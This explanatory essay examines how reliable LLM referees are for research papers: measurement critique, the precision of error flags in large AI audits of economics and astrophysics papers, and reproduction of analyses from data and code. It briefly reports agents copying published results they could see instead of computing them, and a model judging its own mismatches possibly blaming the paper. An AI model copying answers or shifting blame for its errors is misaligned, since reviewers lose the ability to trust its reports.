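Developers expect automated referees to look at measurement. The Referee Project's *Common Research Weakness Enumeration (CRWE)* has an entry for instruments that nobody has validated for the relevant population and research question. But including a weakness in the list doesn't show that models can find it. There also don't seem to be any published counts of how often LLM and human reports object to a measure, so we can't say whether LLMs or human referees neglect measurement.

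Models may miss many questionable measurement practices because these are omissions, as were all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test. A missing source for a scale may be easier to notice than those errors, since a referee can routinely check for one. I therefore expect models to do much better when given Flake and Fried's six questions than when asked for a general review. That expectation fits a test in which separate questions helped GPT-4o find all 11 planted flaws in a short climate-policy study, though that study was much simpler than a real paper.

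### Real knowledge and stock objections

The best argument for using models here is how much text they were trained on. Few human referees know more than a small part of the research on satisfaction questions, and a labour economist who referees the remote-work paper may never have opened a journal of psychological measurement. A model has probably been trained on thousands of articles from that research, and may be able to point out that a scale has failed in a particular country or that another field studies the same concept under a different name.

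But wide reading also gives a model objections that fit almost any paper. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls single-item measures "psychometrically indefensible" for complex psychological phenomena. A model could repeat this about the remote-work paper without thinking about the question used in it. The objection would also miss the main flaw, because if the authors responded by asking ten questions about working life, they would still be measuring the wrong thing, only more reliably.

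Stock objections can be right surprisingly often. In Flake and Fried's example, a referee who objected to every scale on the grounds that the paper gave no source for it would have been right about 40% of the scales, without reading any of the papers. The objection has some value, since Flake and Fried cite research in which measures with less published evidence of validity were less likely to perform well on new data. But a referee who raises it against every scale doesn't help the editor tell which papers have the problem.

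In the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman urges people who use proxies for quality to spell out their assumptions. One such proxy is whether a paper cites a validation study. A model that only checks for a citation will accept the study even if it involved students in another country.

### How to test it

A good experiment would need to distinguish a referee who understands the measure from one who objects to every measure. It would also need flaws that affect the whole paper, which most planted errors do not. Researchers could meet both requirements by starting with large public surveys that contain several measures of the same concept.

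For each survey, they would write two versions of a paper. In one, the authors use a well-supported wellbeing scale. In the other, they use a poor substitute, and the researchers rerun the whole analysis so that every table and conclusion matches it. The flaws could include:

- questions that cover only part of the concept
- a total score that combines two unrelated dimensions but has a high alpha
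- an outcome scale that repeats part of the supposed cause, such as a wellbeing question about commuting in a study of remote work
- a scale that works differently in the groups the authors compare

Each paper should define its concept. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers who disagree about whether aggressiveness includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one of them that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. If a paper states its definition, specialists can judge the measure against it, and the researchers testing the models can drop any paper on which the specialists disagree.

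Some of the sound papers should use a measure that looks bad but has good evidence behind it, such as a single question whose answers closely match scores on a long scale. A referee who relies on stock objections will object to these measures too.

Models and human referees would then review the papers, with each referee seeing only one version of any paper. Some referees would get only the manuscript, and others would also get the questionnaire and the validation studies. Some models would get a general request and others the six questions. A comment would count as a success only if it explained what the measure captures or leaves out, so "The authors should validate their scale" would not count.

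Studies should report the difference between how often a referee makes the objection to flawed papers and how often it does so to sound ones. Suppose one model objects to 90% of the flawed papers and 85% of the sound ones, while another objects to 60% and 10%. The first has higher recall, but its difference is only 5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 papers of each kind. The second has a difference of 50 points, so an editor should take its objections much more seriously.

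## How many of the problems they report are real?

If an LLM referee makes forty comments on a paper, all forty may identify real errors, or only three may. Somebody has to check each comment before acting on it, so a long list only helps if enough of the errors are real to justify the work. In 2026, people ran language models over large collections of finished papers and announced how many errors they had found, but in most cases nobody had checked more than a small part of the list.

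### Why most flagged papers can be sound

Suppose that 10% of the papers submitted to a journal have a grave error, meaning one that undermines the main result. An LLM referee flags 90% of those papers, but also 20% of the sound ones. For 1,000 papers, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

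Only 90 of the 270 flagged papers, or one in three, have a grave error. The referee misses very little, but there are nine sound papers for every flawed one, so even a moderate rate of false alarms swamps the real errors. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

Suppose 10% of papers have a grave error, and a referee flags 90% of those papers (its recall) and 20% of sound papers (its false-flag rate). Then 33% of the papers it flags have a grave error (its precision). Raising recall to 99% would increase precision only to 35%, but halving the false-flag rate to 10% would increase it to 50%.

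Even a careful referee can flag a large share of sound papers if it checks enough points in each. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a referee that checks 22 points per paper will flag about 20% of sound papers, and one that checks 100 will flag about 63%.

Whether a precision of one in three is good enough depends on what the editor does with the flags. If the editor sends the flagged papers to a specialist, the flags save the specialist a lot of time, because one in three of those papers has a grave error, compared with one in ten papers picked at random. But an editor who rejects every flagged paper will turn away 180 sound papers to stop 90 bad ones. The absence of a flag is also informative, since only 10 of the 730 unflagged papers (1.4%) have a grave error.

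### 4,158 issues in 100 economics papers

A base rate of 10% may be realistic even for the best journals. In November 2026, The Economist published an audit it had carried out with Refine, the firm behind Refine.ink. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes the main results. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of the year. It ran several leading AI models on them, and a human reviewer gave the papers a "once-over" for serious errors. The audit raised 4,158 issues, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. The other problems concerned interpretation, or tables that didn't match the text.

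That is about 42 issues per paper, but the count is a poor measure of the papers' quality, because LLM referees write long lists about good papers too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers, it made about 16 comments per paper on those that had done best on measures such as citations, awards and referees' scores, and about 22 per paper on those that had done worst.

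The grave errors must also be a tiny part of the list. If each of the ten papers had three, they would account for 30 of the 4,158 entries, or less than 1%.

The one-in-ten figure is more credible than the total, because a person looked for serious errors. But that person made only a quick check, and the authors might have been able to answer some of the objections. With only 100 papers, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 18% because of chance alone. Refine sells this kind of check, so it benefits when people believe that top journals publish flawed papers. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a good reason for economists with no stake in the firm to check the serious errors.

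### The 1,000 papers written by AI

The Economist compared Refine's result with a scan of the 1,000 policy evaluations that AI had written for Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott between January and April 2026. Their AI verifier reported errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated the paper's headline result.

It is tempting to conclude that AI-written papers are eight times as likely to be badly wrong as human ones (84% against 10%). The Economist itself warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

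- Different systems checked the two sets, and a "severe" error in one may not count as "grave" in the other.
- The 842 comes from an AI verifier, while a person looked at the serious errors in Refine's sample.
- The top five journals reject most of what they receive, and the papers they accept have usually been through several rounds of comments. The 1,000 AI papers had been through no such selection.
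- The AI papers all evaluate policies, while the journals publish every kind of economics, including theory.

False alarms could also affect the two figures very differently. Anyone who knows a referee's recall and false-flag rate can estimate the true share of flawed papers:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

If the verifier were as accurate as the referee in the earlier example, a flagged share of 84.2% would mean that about 92% of the papers had a severe error, because the errors it missed would outnumber its false alarms. If it flagged 75% of sound papers, as the models in Hamroun's test did, the true share would be about 61%. So most of the AI papers probably have a severe error, unless the verifier flags almost everything. False flags matter much more when the flagged share is only 10%. Without the human check, a false-flag rate of 5% would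 mean that only about 6% of the papers had a grave error.

A fairer comparison would mix human and AI papers, hide which were which, run the same verifier on all of them, and have economists check a random sample of the severe errors it reports in each group.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are known for their estimates of rising inequality and research on taxing the rich. In October 2026, an anonymous auditor published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that lists 2,035 problems in 138 of their papers, including coauthored ones. The auditor calls 147 of the problems serious enough to change a headline number.

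The method was more thorough than simply asking a model for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They obtained the appendices and replication data, recalculated the main numbers, checked the cited sources and questioned the assumptions. A third agent, the adjudicator, then tried to refute every problem and discarded the ones it refuted. It also looked for problems both auditors had missed, and graded the remaining problems as major, moderate or minor. The website doesn't mention any check of the problems the adjudicator added.

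The problems average about 15 per paper. The website also states that "69% of papers have at least one", which almost certainly means at least one of the 147 serious problems, since even papers without a serious one have a dozen or more smaller ones. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) took it to mean at least one problem of any kind.

Neither Saez nor Zucman seems to have replied publicly to the audit, and no independent human reviewer seems to have checked its findings. EconoTimes noted that the website cites no such check. All 2,035 findings remain allegations until someone checks them, though some look plausible.

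Some of the reported problems would be fairly easy to check. Tippet and Zucman estimated in July 2026 that a British minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above £100 million would raise £10.41 billion a year. Households would pay only the difference between 2% of their wealth and the income tax they already pay, which the paper assumes is 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, a study cited in the paper puts that figure at 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. The new tax would then take 0.8% of their wealth instead of 1.8%, and total revenue would be about £8.01 billion, or 23% less. A tax economist could check the audit's description against both papers. Tippet and Zucman may still have had a reason for their assumption. EconoTimes also points out that their paper is a discussion document that had not been peer-reviewed, so this isn't a case of referees missing an error.

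Other entries are objections to a choice the authors made openly. One paper by Saez and Zucman treats corporate tax as falling entirely on shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. According to the audit, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 8 to 10 points since 1950 under the agencies' rules, instead of 13. The calculation is useful, but economists disagree about who bears corporate taxes, and counting one side's answer as a "problem" takes a position in that dispute.

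Economists were arguing about such choices long before the audit. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) accuse Auten and Splinter of assigning untaxed partnership income to the owners of sole proprietorships, who are much less rich. This would make the top 1%'s share of income look too small. In this case, though, Auten and Splinter could identify their critics and answer one specific charge.

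The audit reports that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction make the paper's claim too strong (703, compared with 19 that make it too weak). If the problems are real, this suggests that Saez and Zucman made choices that favoured their conclusions, but the audit's procedure could also produce this pattern. The adjudicator graded each problem by how far it "undermines the paper's own headline claim", and an error that makes a claim too weak does not undermine it. Such errors may have been graded minor, and the 97% figure excludes minor problems. The models may also have searched mainly for reasons to doubt each paper.

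The auditor could test this by running the same procedure on papers by economists who reach the opposite conclusions, such as Auten and Splinter. If 97% of the problems reported in those papers also made the claims too strong, the figure would mostly reflect how the models look for problems.

### When a specialist looked

In November 2026, a post on X announced a similar audit of astrophysics, in which Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors". *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, went through a few of the claims about papers he already knew. Torrey is a colleague of Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers.

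The first of the 872 concerned a paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so it wasn't an error. He found the model's suggested correction barely readable, and it relied heavily on a way of calibrating measurements that the field generally avoids. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since he is an author of a study that criticises its claim.

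Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported problems are the AI's own errors, and that the project has made people spend time fixing the AI's mistakes instead of the AI fixing theirs. Torrey checked only a few claims and did not pick them at random, so his checks can't be used to estimate what share of the whole list is real. But they show that an error labelled "major" can turn out to be a disagreement about wording.

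The post was also misleading about the size of the audit. It mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but the models read only 659 papers in detail. Nearly all of the 50,000 got only a screening for signs such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and that screening found very little.

### Where people have checked the list

The best figure for precision on published papers comes from machine learning. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built from two copies of GPT-5. The first looked for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The second re-examined each one to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper across 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal.

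The researchers then reviewed all 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. One of these was a false theorem, which they disproved with a counterexample. Another was a dataset described as 100 times its true size.

So about one reported mistake in six was a false alarm, or nearly one per paper. This is a good result, but it probably overstates the checker's precision a little. The people who judged the mistakes had also built the checker. They sampled only papers in which it had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, about 27% of the collection. The other papers may have fewer real errors, which would lower the checker's precision on them.

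The checker's precision is less clear for substantive mistakes, which matter most to an editor. The checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed about 62 of them. Its precision for that label would be 82% (62 of 76) if it had marked none of the 53 false alarms as substantive, and 48% (62 of 129) if it had marked all of them that way. The researchers also considered 24 of the confirmed mistakes it had called minor to be substantive.

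The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, so an editor who learned only that it had found "errors" in a submission would learn almost nothing about the paper as a whole. Bianchi and colleagues also deliberately excluded matters of judgement, so their 83% figure doesn't apply to objections about measures, samples or causal claims, which take up much of a social science referee's report.

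The other evidence comes from people who used an LLM referee in practice. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and let users vote on its comments. The 1,360 reviews covered many fields, including the social sciences, and contained 27,587 comments. Users voted on 690 of them, liking 407 and disliking 283. The researchers had an LLM sort the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike, and they checked a sample of its labels.

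| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the user dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| The software misread the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

If every liked comment was correct, the false alarms and misread files would make up 127 of the 690 comments, or 18%. That is close to the 17% in *To Err Is Human*, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, and those who did may have been unusually pleased or annoyed. Some may also have liked comments that sounded clever without checking them.

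Precision does not measure whether a comment is important. The trivial comments count as successes because they are true, but they still waste the author's time. A referee that reported only misplaced commas could have perfect precision. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that precision is a more pressing problem than recall in actual use, and that the tool needs to focus on substantial issues.

### Can a second model remove the false alarms?

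Developers often have a second model try to refute each reported problem. Suppose the first model reports 100 problems, of which 60 are real, and the second throws out three quarters of the false alarms and a tenth of the real problems. This leaves 54 real problems and 10 false alarms, so precision rises from 60% to 84%. A third model that did equally well would leave about 49 real problems and 2 or 3 false alarms, a precision of 95%.

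The third model probably wouldn't do as well, because the false alarms that survive the first refutation are the ones that language models fail to catch. The 83.2% in *To Err Is Human* is the precision after GPT-5 had already checked its own list, and the remaining false alarms suggest why the check missed them. In one paper, the PDF-to-text software dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. A second model that reads the same text will get the same wrong formula. Another paper used the letter Z for a quantity that most researchers call p. The paper defined Z clearly, but the checker followed the usual convention, and a second copy of the same model is likely to do so too.

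A refuter is therefore more useful if it has something the first model lacked, such as the original page images, the data, or training by a different company. The Saez–Zucman audit used models from two companies, along with the replication data, but it apparently kept problems that only one of the models had reported. Accepting only problems that both models found independently would have removed more false alarms, but it would also have missed more real errors.

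Refutation also works badly on objections that can't be disproved. One entry in the audit concerns a paper that compares Danish pensioners' savings in their early sixties with the same people's savings in their early seventies. The objection is that the paper assumes their savings would otherwise have looked the same ten years later. An adjudicator can't prove an identification assumption like this one, so the objection survives. It would be more useful to ask whether there is a specific reason to doubt the assumption in this case. A strict refutation step could even make a list worse in this respect, by removing wrong claims about arithmetic, which are easy to disprove, and keeping vague doubts about the design.

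Models may do better when a person has already suggested where the flaw is. The Economist describes an experiment on economic theory papers in which Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw, but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one. A referee who suspects an error in the fifth step of a proof could ask a model about that step and have one answer to check instead of forty.

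### Who pays for a false alarm

Producing a list of problems is now very cheap, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker cost less than $0.50 per paper. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each reported mistake, the five or so on a typical paper take over an hour, and that hour of work costs far more than the machine did. At the same speed, the 42 issues per paper in Refine's audit would take more than ten hours, longer than many referees spend on a whole report.

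This checking often falls to someone other than the person who runs the model. If Saez and Zucman spent 15 minutes on each of the 2,035 problems, they would need about 13 working weeks, and 15 minutes is hardly enough to recalculate a number from tax records. If they don't answer, readers may take their silence as an admission. The auditor is anonymous and loses little if half of the findings turn out to be wrong.

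Reported problems can also damage a reputation before anyone checks them. In the blog post *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) publicised the audit, thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments based on it. He expects many researchers to lose a lot of status because of AI. If specialists later found that most of the 147 serious problems were disputable assumptions, far fewer people would probably hear about it.

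Less famous researchers have fewer ways to defend themselves. A writer in City Journal reports that ChatGPT flagged a coding error he hadn't made. He could tell the claim was false because he knew the code. But if an editor gets the same false claim in a confidential report and rejects the paper, the author may never find out why.

False alarms do much less harm when authors run the check on their own draft. They know the paper, so they can often dismiss a wrong comment in a minute, and nobody else sees it. A precision of one in three may be acceptable for that purpose, especially since a real error is easiest to fix before submission.

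Anyone who publishes a list of errors in other people's work should first have part of it checked. For the Saez–Zucman audit, one could draw 50 of the 147 serious problems at random and give each to two specialists, at least one of them sympathetic to the authors' conclusions. The specialists would classify each problem as false, true but harmless, a disputable assumption, or an error that changes a headline number. If 40 of the 50 fell in the last category, the share among all 147 would probably be between two thirds and nine tenths.

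Checking every reported problem by hand will often be impractical. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. At an hour per article, one person would need nearly two years to check them all, but less than three weeks to check a random sample of 100.

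## Does access to the data and code help?

With the data and code, a referee can find mistakes that can't be detected from the manuscript alone. Language models can now re-run most published analyses whose files are complete, and they often reach the same conclusion as the paper when they write the code themselves. They are less reliable at explaining why a result doesn't match the paper's, which may be due to a mistake in the paper or in their own work.

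### What the manuscript hides

Suppose that 30 of the 480 office workers in the remote-work paper skipped the satisfaction question, and the survey software recorded each blank as 0. The reported office average of 6.6 includes those zeros, so the other 450 office workers averaged 7.04. The remote workers averaged 7.1, so the real gap is 0.06 points instead of 0.5. Nothing in the manuscript looks wrong, but anyone who opens the data file will notice 30 zeros among the office workers and none among the remote workers.

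The code can also reveal exclusions that the authors didn't mention, such as a line that drops everyone who finished the survey in under three minutes. Sometimes a number in the paper doesn't appear anywhere in the code's output, perhaps because the authors changed the analysis and forgot to update a table.

Coding errors are common even in good journals. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) describes an effort to reproduce claims from 110 papers in leading economics and political science journals. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but the reproducers found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

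One error of this kind overturned a conclusion in the *British Journal of Political Science*. An article there had reported that the effects of fact-checks were still detectable after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws that claim because its only statistical support was a number from a model of the wrong outcome. A referee who saw only the article would have had little reason to doubt that number.

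Software can find some inconsistencies without the data. The best-known program, statcheck, uses fixed rules, not a language model, to recalculate p-values from reported test statistics. For example, a t-statistic of 2.10 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.045, so if the reported p-value is 0.004, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues built a similar tool, DORIS, for economics, where most of the numbers are in tables. These programs check only whether the reported numbers agree with each other. The remote-work paper would pass even if 30 of the answers are really blanks, because 0.5 divided by 0.14 is about 3.6, which fits p < 0.001.

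### Re-running, rewriting and repeating

Researchers often use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably, although the checks they refer to can catch different mistakes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, follow a framework by Dreber and Johannesson that separates them:

| Check | Data | For the remote-work paper |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the authors' code | Original | Run the files and see whether 0.5 comes out |
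| Write new code from the paper's description | Original | Calculate the two averages from scratch |
| Robustness check | Original | Compare only people in similar jobs |
| Replication | New | Survey another 800 workers |

The first two are forms of computational reproduction. Re-running the code would repeat the mistake of including the blanks and give 0.5 again. Someone who wrote new code might treat the zeros as missing and get 0.06. A new survey would probably avoid the problem too, unless it used the same software.

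Models can sometimes also attempt a replication if new data already exist. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, whose study of economics articles is discussed in the previous section, mention a project by Muravyev on finance journals. An LLM pipeline rebuilt the main results of 1,328 articles from the underlying databases and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. Psychologists can't do this for most experiments because nobody has collected the new data.

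### Running the authors' code

The main experiment with human teams is already out of date but still a useful baseline. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. The AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, look for coding errors and suggest robustness checks.

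| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The reproduction task was fairly easy, since the organisers had already managed it with small changes such as correcting file paths. The teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without it. Major errors were those that could affect the claims, such as a mistake in a main variable. The assisted teams may have relied on ChatGPT too much, although those that used it less also found fewer errors than those that used it more. That difference could be due to chance.

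The AI-led teams' main problem was that they missed real errors, and many found none. They didn't report significantly more false errors than the other teams.

The article came out in 2026, but the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound. Newer systems do much better at running code. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI workflow that reproduced 87% of 92 studies from start to finish, all of which used instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects. The rest failed because their replication materials were incomplete. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the papers differ and researchers had already reproduced at least one result by hand in 67 of the 92. Still, missing files now seem to be a bigger obstacle than the models' ability to run code.

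Missing data and code are a serious obstacle in some fields. According to Econlib, about half of articles in economics and political science share data or code, compared with fewer than one in ten in education.

### Discrepancies in 3,460 articles

Schwartz and colleagues ran this kind of check on a much larger scale. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. A language model then tried to reproduce the original calculations and compare them with the published results. This workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles, or 78%.

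That figure can be consistent with Brodeur, Mikola and Cook's finding that 85% of results were fully reproducible, because an economics article contains so many numbers. The 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues studied had an average of 296 numbers in their tables, not counting online appendices. If one number in 200 failed to match, and mismatches were independent, 77% of such papers would contain at least one mismatch. So the discrepancy rate could be 78% even if nearly all of the published numbers were right.

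The 3,460 articles include some whose only discrepancy is in the appendix. The count alone doesn't show how many discrepancies affect a main result or how many a person has confirmed, so it doesn't tell us what share of top economics articles are wrong. Some of the flags may also be model errors. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check that the workflow interpreted the original code correctly, which implies that a mismatch can come from a misinterpretation. The numbers may also change, because the computing is less complete for appendices than for the articles themselves.

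Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and benefits from evidence that they can do this work. Anthropic did not endorse the results. The planned public release of the workflow should let outsiders check some of the flags.

The workflow also tested how much the results depend on a few data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. Small estimates can easily change that much. Suppose the 40 remote-working parents in the remote-work paper average 7.0, and the other parents average 6.9. If one of the 40 answered 0, removing that person raises the remote average by about 0.18, which nearly triples the gap of 0.1. The check is useful when the paper's conclusion depends on the fragile estimate, and much less useful when the estimate is one of dozens in a table and the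 authors never claimed it differed from zero.

The same access makes audits of individual researchers possible, such as the one of Saez and Zucman.

### Writing new code

Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce a paper's results from the data and a description of the method, without the original code. They used 48 papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. One model summarised each paper's methods without the results and blanked out the numbers in the paper's tables. An agent then received the summary, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write code to fill in the tables.

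These precautions were necessary because the agents in early versions of the set-up could see the published results and often copied them. An editor who asks a model to confirm a number should therefore make sure that the model calculates it rather than copying it from the manuscript.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, got the same sign as the original for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. Over 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values, which is roughly the original 95% confidence interval. But it produced only 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the total. The top grade required deviations of at most 2%, and even the agent that earned it most often did so for only about a quarter of the tables it filled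 in.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave the model more freedom. They took 180 psychology, economics and political science studies from the SCORE project and wrote each study's central claim in plain language. Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim, the paper and a data file, but not the original code. Five times for each study, it chose the variables and the statistical model, ran the analysis, and decided whether the data supported the claim.

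The researchers converted the results into Cohen's d, a standardised effect size. For two groups, this is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. They counted an effect as recovered if the average of the five runs was within 0.05 of the original. In the remote-work paper, where d is about 0.26, an average gap between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 points would count as recovered.

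Eleven studies produced no usable estimate. For the other 169, Claude recovered the effect size in 24% with the strict tolerance and in 50% with a looser tolerance of 0.20. It reached the original conclusion in 80%. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better on effect sizes (34% with the strict tolerance) and about the same on conclusions (81%).

The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answered "supported" every time would presumably have scored close to 100%. The claims came from published papers that reported support for them. The study shows that Claude often agrees with published findings, but not whether it would disagree with findings that were wrong.

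### Why the numbers don't match

When the original data weren't available, Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a later replication. Replications often give a different effect, so some of the mismatches in their study had nothing to do with the model or the original analysis. The 24% therefore mixes reproduction with replication. In 82 studies that also had human reanalyses, most of them with the original data, Claude recovered 40% of the effect sizes.

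Another reason is that a short claim leaves many choices about the analysis open. The human analysts recovered only 28% of the effect sizes in those 82 studies and reached the original conclusion in 83%, compared with 95% for Claude. The humans could use any analysis they could defend, while Claude was supposed to test the claim using the paper. That may have kept Claude closer to the original analysis, so its higher rate doesn't show that it is the better analyst.

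Claude may not have been following the authors' method very closely either. When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, Claude still recovered 24% of the effect sizes, and with only the abstract it recovered 22%. They suggest that the model mostly picks a plausible analysis from the claim and the structure of the data. Such an analysis can be useful as an independent opinion, but it is a poor check on whether the authors did what they wrote.

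Models also make plain mistakes. In nine runs, a model ran a test on five observations and reported the wrong kind of statistic, which led to a Cohen's d of about 40,000. The researchers caught these errors because the values were absurd. A similar error that led to a d of 0.4 would have been much harder to notice.

In the more tightly controlled test by Kohler and colleagues, incomplete descriptions seem to have caused much of the trouble. For one paper, Claude Code had to work out which value in the data meant support for the Democrats. It assumed 100, but the correct value was 200, which the paper didn't mention. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) similarly attributes reproducibility failures to unstated choices about missing values, sample restrictions and variable transformations.

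Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the agents' code with the original papers' code and identify the cause of each mismatch. It attributed the largest share to papers that described the analysis incompletely or contradicted their own code. These mismatches don't imply that the papers' findings were wrong. The agents' errors were the second largest cause, but they accounted for only a small share of the strongest agents' mismatches. Missing data and mistakes in the summaries of the methods explained most of the rest.

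The breakdown of causes is only approximate. People checked 53 of the mismatches and agreed that 49 were meaningful. Of those 49, they confirmed the cause in 33, were unsure about 10, and disagreed with 6. In some cases GPT-5.4 judged its own work, and a model doing that may sometimes attribute its own mistake to an unclear paper. The share of mismatches attributed to agent error also changed when Claude was the judge.

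If a model's number differs from the published one, an editor therefore has reason to send the authors the model's code and ask where the two analyses diverge. The authors can often answer quickly, for instance by pointing out that 200 is the code for Democrats, and then add the missing detail to the paper. This seems worth doing because the check is cheap. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5, while Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for reproducing one study at ten top economics journals.

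### When a wrong result reproduces perfectly

Even a perfect match can't rescue a bad design. Suppose a company introduces remote work in one office in year 2 and in another in year 3. Without the policy, average satisfaction would have stayed at 6.5 in both. Remote work raises it by 0.2 points in the first year and by 0.8 in the second, as people get used to it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
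| Early office | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Late office | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Economists have often analysed such data with a two-way fixed effects regression, which here averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, satisfaction rises by 0.2 in the early office and stays the same in the late one, which gives an effect of 0.2. Between years 2 and 3, it rises by 0.2 in the late office and by 0.6 in the early one, which gives −0.4. The average is −0.1, so the researchers would report that remote work makes people less satisfied, although it made them more satisfied in both offices.

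The regression mistakenly uses the early office as a comparison group after it has gone remote, when its satisfaction is still rising because of the policy. Running the code will give −0.1, and so will a model's new code written from the paper's description, because the paper describes the regression correctly. To catch the mistake, the referee has to know that this method can fail when the policy starts at different times in different offices and its effect grows over time.

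*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) re-estimated published results with newer difference-in-differences estimators. The researchers first ran the original code, which exactly reproduced 279 of 301 printed values (93%). That rate is excellent, but reproducing a result doesn't show whether the original method was suitable.

A better regression wouldn't fix the measure either, since the survey would still ask only about working life.

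Sometimes both the code and the design are wrong. The blog post *Can AI do replications?* tests models on known flaws in a published study, including one in an analysis of people before and after they moved. The method described in the text was wrong because it didn't use the moves, and the code didn't implement that method. GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for 16 minutes and was confused by the authors' presentation of it. If a referee reported only the mismatch between text and code, the authors could correct the code, reproduce their new numbers exactly, and still have an analysis that doesn't use the moves.

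## Do their reviews and ratings match expert judgement?

Much of a referee's work, such as judging a paper's importance, has no known correct answer, so researchers compare the model's opinion with an expert's. In a study of economics and social science papers, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an expert about as closely as a second expert did. Whole reviews are harder to compare, because which review is rated better seems to depend on who judges them.

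### Ratings on seven criteria

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with the experts whom The Unjournal pays to evaluate working papers in fields such as development economics, health policy and environmental economics. Most papers had two experts, who each rated the paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. The ratings are percentiles, so a 70 for methods means the expert considers the paper's methods better than those of 70% of the serious research they have recently seen in the area.

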